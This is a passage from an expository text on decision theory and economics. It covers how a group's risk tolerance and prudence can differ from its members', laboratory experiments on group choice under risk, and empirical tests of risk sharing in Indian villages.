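The variance of members' slopes can outweigh their curvature even when everyone has identical tastes. Suppose that everyone's risk tolerance is the concave function wealth to the power 0.75, and that the weights give one person wealth of 10,000 and a hundred others wealth of 1 each. The slope of tolerance is then 0.075 for the rich person and 0.75 for the poor ones. In the formula for T″, the members' curvature contributes about −0.000017 and the variance of their slopes about +0.000034, so the group's tolerance is convex. Hara and colleagues make the general point that inequality alone can cause this convexity.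 With equal weights, everyone would have the same wealth and the same slope, so the variance would be zero and the group's tolerance would be concave like its members'.

An economist who infers individual attitudes from a group's behaviour can therefore go wrong. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Hara and Kuzmics (2004) give an example based on Italian household data, in which Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella found concave tolerance and some variety in attitudes to risk. As a group, such households could have convex tolerance. Someone who assumed that each household had the same attitude as the group would conclude that individual tolerance was convex. By a result of Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser, this would imply that younger people hold more risky assets than equally wealthy older people. Other Italian data contradict that prediction, but the contradiction would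 arise entirely from treating the group as a typical member.

A group's utility function reveals little about its members. Hara (2007), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, considers any increasing, concave utility function for the group and any way of dividing the total that gives every member more when there is more to divide. He proves that some set of risk-averse members would find that division efficient and would have that group utility function. So if we know only that the members are risk-averse, we can conclude only that the group is risk-averse too. In a market, a group can be risk-averse even if its members are not. *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences* describes an economy made up entirely of risk-seekers that is risk-averse in aggregate.

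### A group whose prudence rises with wealth

Prudence falls with wealth for many of the functions that economists use, including logarithms and powers. Differentiating P = (1 + T′)/T shows what this requires: prudence falls if and only if

T × T″ < T′(1 + T′).

Anything that makes tolerance more convex makes this harder to satisfy, and differences between members do exactly that.

Suppose a cautious member holds 200 and has a constant relative risk aversion of 10, while a bold member holds 1 and has a constant relative risk aversion of 0.2. The cautious member's risk tolerance is 200/10 = 20, with a slope of 0.1. The bold member's is 1/0.2 = 5, with a slope of 5. Each member's prudence falls as they get richer.

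The group's tolerance is 25, of which the cautious member has 80% and the bold member 20%. Its slope is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.08. Both members' tolerances are straight lines, so T × T″ is just the variance of the slopes:

0.8 × (0.1 − 1.08)² + 0.2 × (5 − 1.08)² ≈ 3.84.

The limit is 1.08 × 2.08 ≈ 2.25, so the group's prudence is rising. With the weights fixed, Borch's condition determines how the two members would divide other totals.

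| Total wealth | Cautious member | Bold member | Group risk tolerance | Group prudence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 184.9 | 0.02 | 18.6 | 0.061 |
| 201 | 200 | 1 | 25 | 0.083 |
| 206 | 203.5 | 2.4 | 32.4 | 0.090 |
| 219 | 209.4 | 10 | 70.9 | 0.064 |

As the group's total wealth rises from 185 to 206, its prudence rises by about half, although both members get richer and less prudent. The bold member has so little money that their prudence is much higher than the cautious member's, at 1.2 compared with 0.055 when the total is 201. This has little effect on the group's prudence at 185, where the bold member bears less than 1% of any small risk, but it has far more effect at 206, where they bear 37%. Above 206, the bold member's prudence falls fast enough to bring the group's down again.

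This affects spending as well as saving. Kimball shows that, at a given level of spending, a risk to future income makes people spend more of each extra dollar when prudence falls with wealth, and less when it rises with wealth. A pair whose future wealth is between 185 and 206 could therefore respond to a small income risk by spending less of an extra dollar, although either partner alone would spend more.

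In the same example, an economist could measure the group's risk tolerance correctly and still misjudge its prudence. Suppose the economist knows that T is 25 at a total of 201, but assumes that the group has constant relative risk aversion because each member does. The economist would then calculate a slope of 25/201, or about 0.12, and prudence of 1.12/25, or about 0.045, which is little more than half the true figure.

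Financial economists face this problem when they model a whole economy as one representative consumer. Hara and colleagues point out that assuming constant relative risk aversion for this consumer makes the economy look less prudent than it is. The model then predicts too little saving against risk and too high an interest rate on safe assets. Hara and colleagues cite a study by Robert Barsky and colleagues that found a median relative risk aversion of about 7, with 5% of people at 33 or higher and 5% at 1.3 or lower. If each person's relative risk aversion is constant, the representative consumer's would fall from above 33 to below 1.3 as an economy grew from extreme poverty to extreme wealth. By Hara and colleagues' rough calculation, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares would fall from about 2% to 0.07%.

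### Does a second risk make the group more careful?

People who face a risk they can't insure, such as losing their job, tend to put less money into risky investments. Economists call such a risk a background risk. Not every risk-averse utility function produces this behaviour, but Kimball's later paper, *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993), identifies a class that does.

A person has standard risk aversion if any risk that makes a small loss of wealth more painful also makes every undesirable, independent risk more painful. Someone who is risk-averse and always wants more money has standard risk aversion exactly when both their risk aversion and their prudence fall as their wealth rises. Someone with standard risk aversion who is forced to bear an undesirable risk will invest less in a risky asset with an independent return.

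To see why both conditions matter, let ψ be the certain loss that would have the same effect on expected marginal utility as the background risk. At a wealth of w, the person then has the marginal utility of someone with w − ψ. If A(w) is their original risk aversion, their risk aversion in the presence of the background risk is

A(w − ψ) × (1 − ψ′),

where ψ′ is the rate at which ψ changes with wealth. If risk aversion falls with wealth and ψ is positive, the first factor is larger than A(w), because the person behaves as though poorer. If prudence falls with wealth, ψ shrinks as wealth grows, so ψ′ is negative and the second factor is above 1. Both effects make the person more careful. If prudence rises with wealth, the second factor can drop below 1 and work against the first.

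Suen shows that this can happen to a couple even when neither partner would respond that way alone. One partner has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of 10, and the other has constant relative risk aversion of 0.4. Their combined wealth is 4.5, and they can invest in an asset that gains 24% or loses 20%, relative to a safe one, with equal probability. They can borrow to invest, and without any other risk they put 5.093 into the asset.

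Suen then adds a background risk that costs the partners 2, changes nothing or brings in 2.6, each with probability one third. If each partner faced a risk of this kind alone, the one with exponential utility would leave their investment unchanged and the other would reduce theirs, but together they increase their investment to 5.105.

The increase is only about a quarter of 1%, and the background risk is unusual because its average payoff of 0.2 almost cancels its precautionary effect. The certain loss ψ is therefore close to zero, so the couple hardly behave as though they were poorer, and rising prudence is almost the only effect left.

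A small background risk that pays nothing on average makes a group more risk-averse as long as T × T″ is less than 2T′(1 + T′), which is twice the limit for falling prudence. The cautious and bold members meet this condition at a total of 201, where T × T″ is 3.84 and the limit is 4.49. They fail it at a total of about 198, where the bold member has 0.5, because T × T″ is about 2.40 and the limit is 2.15. An even chance of gaining or losing 1 then makes the group less averse to other risks, though by less than a tenth of 1%. Either member would instead become more averse if they alone faced a risk of this kind that was small enough for them to bear.

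### Which groups are safe?

Suen gives a condition that rules these reversals out. The formula for T″ can be rearranged as

T × T″ = Σ sᵢ[TᵢTᵢ″ + (Tᵢ′)²] − (T′)².

Each expression in square brackets is half the second derivative of Tᵢ². So if the square of every member's tolerance is concave, none of these expressions is positive, and the group's tolerance is concave. If every member's tolerance also rises with wealth, T × T″ is at most zero and T′(1 + T′) is positive. The group's prudence therefore falls as its wealth rises, so the group has standard risk aversion.

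This condition is sufficient but much stronger than necessary. If tolerance is a multiple of wealth raised to some power, the power can't be more than one half. Logarithmic utility fails the condition because its tolerance equals wealth, w, and the square of w is convex. Yet a group whose members all have logarithmic utility also has logarithmic utility, and so has standard risk aversion.

If everyone has constant relative risk aversion of at least 1, the slopes of their tolerances all lie between 0 and 1. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 whose average is T′ is at most T′(1 − T′), which is less than T′(1 + T′). The group's prudence therefore falls with wealth, however different its members are and whatever their weights. Both of the troublesome pairs included someone with a relative risk aversion below 1. Since Barsky and colleagues found that only 5% of people were at 1.3 or lower,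 such groups are probably uncommon, at least if constant relative risk aversion describes people well.

A group can also lose properties that depend on still higher derivatives. Economists call a person temperate if the fourth derivative of their utility is negative. According to Suen, a 2014 paper by Patricia Apps and co-authors shows that a group of temperate people need not be temperate. Suen's condition prevents this too, because prudence that falls with wealth implies a negative fourth derivative.

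### Two bad gambles

Standard risk aversion is a stricter version of proper risk aversion, which Pratt and Zeckhauser introduced in 1987. Suppose someone would turn down each of two independent gambles, but has to take one of them. It seems reasonable that they should still turn down the other, and a properly risk-averse person always would. Pratt and Zeckhauser think that people who understood this condition well would insist on it in any utility function they used to guide their decisions.

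The cautious and bold members both have proper risk aversion, but their group's utility function does not. At a total of 198, the group would turn down some small gamble offered alone but accept it if the group also had to bear an independent risk that pays nothing on average.

Pratt and Zeckhauser reach a more reassuring result for groups that have not fixed their weights and must agree unanimously. Such a group finds a gamble unacceptable if there is no way to divide it that every member would accept. They prove that if all the members have proper risk aversion and the group divides each gamble separately, two independent gambles that are each unacceptable to the group are also unacceptable as a pair.

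The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that neither gamble is acceptable to the group alone, but that everyone would accept their part of both together. For each gamble, there is a payment that would make a member just willing to take their part of it alone. A negative payment means that the member would pay to take part. If a member with proper risk aversion accepts both parts together, their two payments can't add up to more than zero. The payments to all the members for both gambles therefore total zero or less, so the total for at least one of the gambles is zero or less. The members could take that gamble alone and make those payments among themselves, and nobody would object. That gamble is therefore acceptable to the group, which contradicts the assumption.

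Separate division is a real restriction, because a group outside the HARA class usually does better by pooling its risks and dividing the total. Pratt and Zeckhauser conjecture that the result also holds for pooled risks. They found no counterexample in a computer-aided search but had no proof.

The definition of forcing a bad gamble on a group also needs care. Suppose two members must share a small gamble, and they divide it equally except that the second also pays the first a large sum. The first member is now much richer and may be willing to take another gamble that the group had turned down, even without the second member's help. This change comes from the payment rather than the small gamble, and one person facing two gambles has nobody to receive such a payment from.

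### Does a bolder member make a bolder group?

So far the members' tastes have stayed the same while their wealth changed. *Collective risk aversion* (Jouini, Napp and Nocetti, 2013) shows that a group can become less tolerant of risk when one of its members becomes more tolerant. For two people with constant relative risk aversion who share risks efficiently, the group's tolerance at a given total wealth either keeps rising as one member's tolerance increases, or rises at first and then falls.

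Suppose one member has logarithmic utility, the other has a relative risk aversion of one half, and equal weights give each of them 1 when the total is 2. The second member's relative risk aversion then falls to one third. We keep the weights equal and scale the second member's new utility function so that the two still divide a total of 2 equally.

| Total wealth | Group tolerance before | Group tolerance after |
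|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 110 | 210 | 321 |

At a total wealth of 0.11, the group becomes less tolerant of risk. The second member is now willing to bear more risk per unit of wealth, but efficient sharing also leaves them with less wealth when the total is low. Their wealth drops from 0.01 to about 0.0013, which outweighs the increase in the risk they will bear per unit.

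The result depends on how we scale the new utility function. With the scaling used here, the division of a total of 2 stays the same, and at that total a bolder member makes the group bolder. Fleurbaey and Zuber give everyone's utility the same slope at the poverty line, so in effect they choose a total that puts everyone at that line.

If the division of wealth doesn't change, differences in risk aversion make a group bolder than its members' average risk aversion would suggest. Suppose two partners have 50 each, and each partner's risk tolerance is their wealth divided by their relative risk aversion. If both have a relative risk aversion of 4, their combined tolerance is 12.5 + 12.5 = 25. If one has 2 and the other has 6, the average is still 4, but their combined tolerance is 25 + 8.3 = 33.3, and the more tolerant partner takes on most of the risk. *Intra-household risk sharing in collective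 portfolio choice model* finds this effect in a model of how couples invest over their lives, where couples whose risk aversion differs more hold a larger share of their wealth in stocks. It also reports supporting evidence from real couples. The effect doesn't require two incomes, so it is separate from the benefit of earnings that rise and fall at different times.

Instead of weighting its members' utilities, a household could divide each risky prospect to maximise the sum of its members' certainty equivalents. A member's certainty equivalent is the certain amount they would find as good as their risky share. This household is never more risk-averse than any of its members, because it can always give the whole prospect to whoever values it most. Chambers and Echenique (2012), in *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, look for all the rules that make a household less risk-averse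 than each member while satisfying the Pareto principle and an invariance condition. The sum of certainty equivalents is the only such rule that never ranks a compromise between two riskless divisions below both. Chambers (2012), in *Inequality aversion and risk aversion*, shows that if the household also cares about how equal the certainty equivalents are, it becomes more risk-averse about total wealth the more it dislikes inequality, even if no member has become more cautious.

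## Do real groups choose as expected-utility maximisers?

Harsanyi's theorem is proven, so no experiment can refute it, but researchers can test whether a particular group satisfies its premises. In the laboratory they mostly test Independence, by asking groups pairs of questions that any expected-utility maximiser would answer the same way. In the field they usually observe what people consume rather than how they choose between lotteries, so they test whether households share risks efficiently, as a syndicate with fixed weights would.

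### Voting and talking

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, recruited 156 students in Rotterdam for sessions of three. Everyone first chose alone between pairs of lotteries. Then 21 trios chose by majority vote, 18 had to agree unanimously, and the members of the other 13 kept choosing alone as a control. The groups could talk freely before deciding. Finally, everyone chose alone again. The experimenters paid out one randomly drawn choice. If it was a group choice, all three members received the same amount, so they could disagree about risk but not about who should get the money.

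A group's choices can differ from its members' choices for two reasons. Voting can produce a new pattern of choices even if nobody changes their mind. Baillon and colleagues estimated this effect by working out how each trio would have voted from its members' first solitary choices. Discussion can also change what members want, and lasting changes should show up when they choose alone again.

Some of the questions had a right answer that was hard to see. In one, the first lottery has a 20% chance of €35, a 5% chance of €30 and a 15% chance of €5. The second has a 25% chance of €35, a 10% chance of €10 and a 5% chance of €5. Otherwise both pay nothing. The second lottery is better because it is the same as the first, except that the €30 prize is raised to €35 and two thirds of the chance of €5 becomes a chance of €10. Any expected-utility maximiser who likes money would choose it. But someone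 who looks only at the amounts may think the first is better, because its middle prize is €30 rather than €10.

In the control sessions, about 40% of answers to such questions were right in the first round, about 50% in the second and nearly 60% in the third. Groups improved faster than this only when someone in the discussion argued that one lottery was better prize for prize, which happened in nearly 40% of groups. Members of those groups also did better when they chose alone afterwards. Discussion seems to help by spreading a good argument. However, the experimenters did not decide which groups would hear one, and the majority-vote groups that heard one already differed from the other majority-vote groups in the first round.

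### How a vote can break Independence

The other questions tested Independence, using two kinds of problem that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. In one, students chose between €8 for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of €25, a 60% chance of €8 and a 20% chance of nothing. They also chose between a 40% chance of €8 and a 20% chance of €25. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 60% chance of €8 is replaced by a 60% chance of nothing in both options, so under Independence a person should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

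When the students first answered these pairs of questions alone, half of their answers violated Independence, and neither group rule made the answers more consistent. 45% of the answers switched from risky to safe and only 5% from safe to risky, although most earlier researchers had found switches from safe to risky more common.

In the other kind of problem, the second question divides every chance of winning by four, so a certain €18 becomes a 25% chance of €18. When students chose alone, 41% of their answers switched from safe to risky, and groups showed this pattern more often. The simulated votes showed the same increase, which disappeared when students chose alone again, so voting caused it rather than discussion.

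Three members with the following answers show how this can happen.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| First member | safe | safe |
| Second member | risky | risky |
| Third member | safe | risky |
| Majority | safe | risky |

Two of the three members satisfy Independence, but their group does not. Baillon and colleagues consider a population in which 30% of people always choose the safe option, 30% always choose the risky one and 40% switch from safe to risky. They calculate that 60% of people are then consistent, but only 43% of randomly formed trios are. Voting can also make groups more consistent than individuals. If 40% of people always choose the safe option and the rest are evenly divided between the two ways of switching, only that 40% are consistent, but 57% of trios are.

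If every member of a group is consistent, the group's majority votes on a pair of questions like this will be consistent too, because each member votes the same way both times. On such a pair, majority voting can only amplify or cancel inconsistencies that some members already have. With three or more options, voting can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent, as the farm partners found.

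### Which theory fits pairs best?

Morone and Morone (2012), in *Are small groups expected utility?*, asked 38 students in Bari to make 100 choices between lotteries, first alone and then in anonymous pairs that communicated by computer. They fitted five theories of choice to each student's and each pair's choices. For individuals, expected utility fitted about as well as its closest rival, disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what the lottery was worth to them. For pairs, disappointment aversion fitted best and expected utility came third. Morone and Morone conclude that small groups do not maximise expected utility even if their members do.

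This is a strong conclusion to draw from 19 pairs. Disappointment aversion fitted best for 7 of them and expected utility for 4. At the 5% significance level, disappointment aversion fitted better than expected utility for 9 of the 19 pairs and 12 of the 38 individuals. At the 1% level, it did so for only 1 pair and 6 individuals, a smaller share of the pairs than of the individuals. The students also answered all 100 questions alone before answering them in pairs, so practice or boredom could explain part of the difference.

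### Do groups take more risk or less?

Until 1961, most social psychologists expected groups to favour compromise and caution. That year James Stoner gave people a questionnaire about 12 imagined life situations and found that they chose riskier options in groups than alone. A year later, Frode Nordhöy found shifts towards caution. Experiments with money have also had mixed results. Morone, Nemore and Temerario (2017), in *Individual and group preferences over risk*, list five studies in which groups were more cautious than individuals, two in which they were less cautious, and one that found no significant difference.

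Majority voting alone may shift a group's attitude to risk. Morone and colleagues had 300 students in Spain make ten choices alone, then combined their answers by majority rule into imaginary groups of 3, 5, 15 and 25. The groups of 3 and 5 were about as cautious as individuals. The groups of 25 were more willing to take risks, with relative risk aversion about 0.12 lower. This is likely because a majority vote in a large group follows the typical member, so a few very cautious members have little effect. In a population whose typical member is cautious, large groups might instead be more cautious than individuals. The study also had only 12 groups of 25, all formed from the same 300 students.

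Voting also reduced erratic answers. As the chance of the higher prize rises from one question to the next, someone with stable preferences should switch from the safer lottery to the riskier one at most once. Ten per cent of individuals switched more than once, compared with 6% of the groups of three and none of the groups of 15 or 25.

Eliaz, Ray and Razin (2006), in *Choice Shifts in Groups*, explain how members might vote differently from how they would choose alone, even if nobody persuades them. A member's vote matters only when it decides the outcome. Otherwise the group gets the same result either way, so the prospects from voting for each option have this part in common. Under Independence, the common part should make no difference, so an expected-utility maximiser votes for whatever they would choose alone.

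A pessimistic member instead weights each possible improvement by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose a safe option gives this member a utility of 0.25, and a risky one gives an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.5² = 0.25. The member would be indifferent between them when choosing alone. In the group, the member has a 50% chance of casting the deciding vote, and otherwise the rest of the group will choose the risky option.

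Voting for risk makes the risky option certain, which is worth 0.25. Voting for safety produces an even chance of the safe or the risky option. This gives a 75% chance of at least 0.25 and a 25% chance of 1, so it is worth

0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19.

The member therefore votes for risk. If the others would take the safe option instead, voting for risk would produce the mixture worth 0.19, so the member votes for safety. This member dislikes mixing two equally good options, whereas the groups that cared about fair chances preferred a coin flip to either of its results.

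Eliaz and colleagues prove a general result for rank-dependent utility, a family of theories that includes this example. People show the usual Allais pattern if and only if they shift towards risk when the others are unlikely enough to choose the safe option, and towards caution when the others are likely enough to choose it. The direction of the shift should therefore depend on the voting rule. Members should lean towards risk if the group gets the risky option whenever it fails to agree, and towards caution if it needs unanimity to give up a safe status quo.

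This explains shifts in both directions, which psychologists had struggled to explain with the older idea that groups take risks because nobody feels fully responsible. But it is a theorem about how people with certain preferences would vote, and members of real groups also talk, which may change their attitudes. It also doesn't cover people with the reverse of the usual Allais pattern, which was the more common violation in the Rotterdam questions about €8 and €25.

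### Do villagers share their risks?

Townsend (1994), in *Risk and Insurance in Village India*, studied three poor farming villages in southern India, using data from 1975 to 1984 on about 40 households in each. If a village shares risks like a syndicate with fixed weights, a household's own harvest or illness should not affect its consumption, given the village's average consumption. A village that passes this test may still not choose its crops or investments as one person would.

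The test allows for any method of sharing, including gifts, loans and sales of bullocks, because it is based only on what people end up consuming. Townsend rejected full insurance, but the departures from it were small. An extra 100 rupees of total income or crop profit was associated with at most 14 rupees of extra consumption, and typically about 5. Each household could also have smoothed its own consumption by saving and borrowing. But local interest rates were between 18% and 60%, and Townsend notes that at those rates the standard model of such behaviour would predict larger effects of income on consumption.

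Some households were badly insured, which the averages don't show. In the village of Aurepalle, landless households consumed about 36 rupees more for each extra 100 rupees of income, compared with 4 rupees more for farmers. In the other two villages, the gap between the two groups was only 2 or 3 rupees.

### How different tastes can look like poor insurance

Townsend's main tests assume that all households are equally averse to risk. Mazzocco and Saini (2012), in *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, point out that this assumption can make efficient sharing look inefficient.

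Suppose the two members of the earlier syndicate with exponential utility, whose risk tolerances are 10 and 30, are households in a village. A drought reduces their combined income by 40. The more cautious household grows a hardy crop and loses 5, while the bolder one grows a riskier crop and loses 35. Under efficient sharing, the cautious household cuts its consumption by 10 and the bolder one by 30, in proportion to their risk tolerances. An economist who assumes they have identical preferences expects each to cut by 20. The economist sees that the household that lost more income also cut its consumption more, and wrongly concludes that the two are not fully insuring each other.

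The mistake does not average out over time, because in good years the bold household both earns more and consumes more of the surplus. Mazzocco and Saini prove that the estimated effect of income is biased upwards whenever bolder households' incomes rise and fall more with the village's fortunes. That condition is plausible, because people who mind risk less may choose riskier work.

Their own method compares households in pairs and estimates how much each spends at different levels of the pair's combined spending. If two households have the same preferences and share efficiently, the one with the greater weight always spends more. If the two spending curves cross, the households' preferences must differ or they are not sharing efficiently. If one household spends less as the pair's total rises, the two are not sharing efficiently, whatever their preferences.

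Mazzocco and Saini applied this method to data from the same three villages. They rejected identical preferences. They also rejected efficient sharing within villages, but not within castes, the hereditary groups to which households belong. In their published results, the usual test rejected efficient sharing in all 13 caste groups they studied, so allowing for different preferences seemed to reverse the finding for castes.

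Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018), in a comment on the paper, showed that most of this contrast came from errors. One table gave the effect of village spending instead of the effect of a household's own income. The usual test for castes also used average spending in the village instead of in the caste. After both corrections, the test rejected efficiency in 5 of the 13 castes. But 13 independent tests at the 10% level have about a 75% chance of producing at least one false rejection. When Shrinivas and Fafchamps adjusted for this, only one caste still failed. Mazzocco and Saini acknowledged the errors in an erratum.

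Their theoretical point is still valid, but it made little difference in these villages. Some of the caste results are also too imprecise to show that sharing was efficient. For one caste in Aurepalle, an extra 100 rupees of non-labour income could have raised spending by anything from nothing to about 20 rupees.

### Newer evidence from villages and families

*Intertemporal Risk Pooling in Village Economies* (2025) uses monthly records from 1,296 households in 30 Indian villages between 2010 and 2015 and, unlike the earlier tests, allows for savings. It again rejects full pooling but finds only a small departure from it. When a household's income and liquid wealth together change by 100 rupees, its consumption changes by about 2 rupees. Correcting for differences in patience and risk aversion barely alters this figure. Unlike in the earlier data, households in these villages pool risk more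 within the whole village than within sub-castes.

Family ties may matter too. In *Heterogeneity and Risk Sharing in Village Economies*, Chiappori, Samphantharak and colleagues could not reject full insurance among Thai households with relatives in the same village, although households differed widely in risk aversion. In the United States, however, Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff found that the consumption of related households depended on their own incomes. Townsend suggests that this may partly be because they mostly gave all the relatives equal weights. If a richer household has a greater weight, it will consume more even when the family shares every risk.

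### Ought a group to pass these tests?

These data cannot show whether a group ought to satisfy the axioms. A family that insists on tossing a coin for its only concert ticket violates Independence, and so does a trio that misreads a question. Their choices alone do not reveal that the family acted on principle and the trio made a mistake.

In Rotterdam, discussion improved the students' answers to questions whose right answer was hard to spot, but hardly affected their Allais choices. People tend to correct a mistake once someone points it out, but the fact that the students did not talk one another out of these choices in a short conversation does not show that they had good reasons for them.

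Efficient sharing can also be unfair, since a village could insure everyone perfectly against bad harvests and still leave most of its people poor every year. The 2025 study estimated each household's weight, assuming that its village pooled risk fully, and found that about 88% of households had less than an equal share of the total weight.
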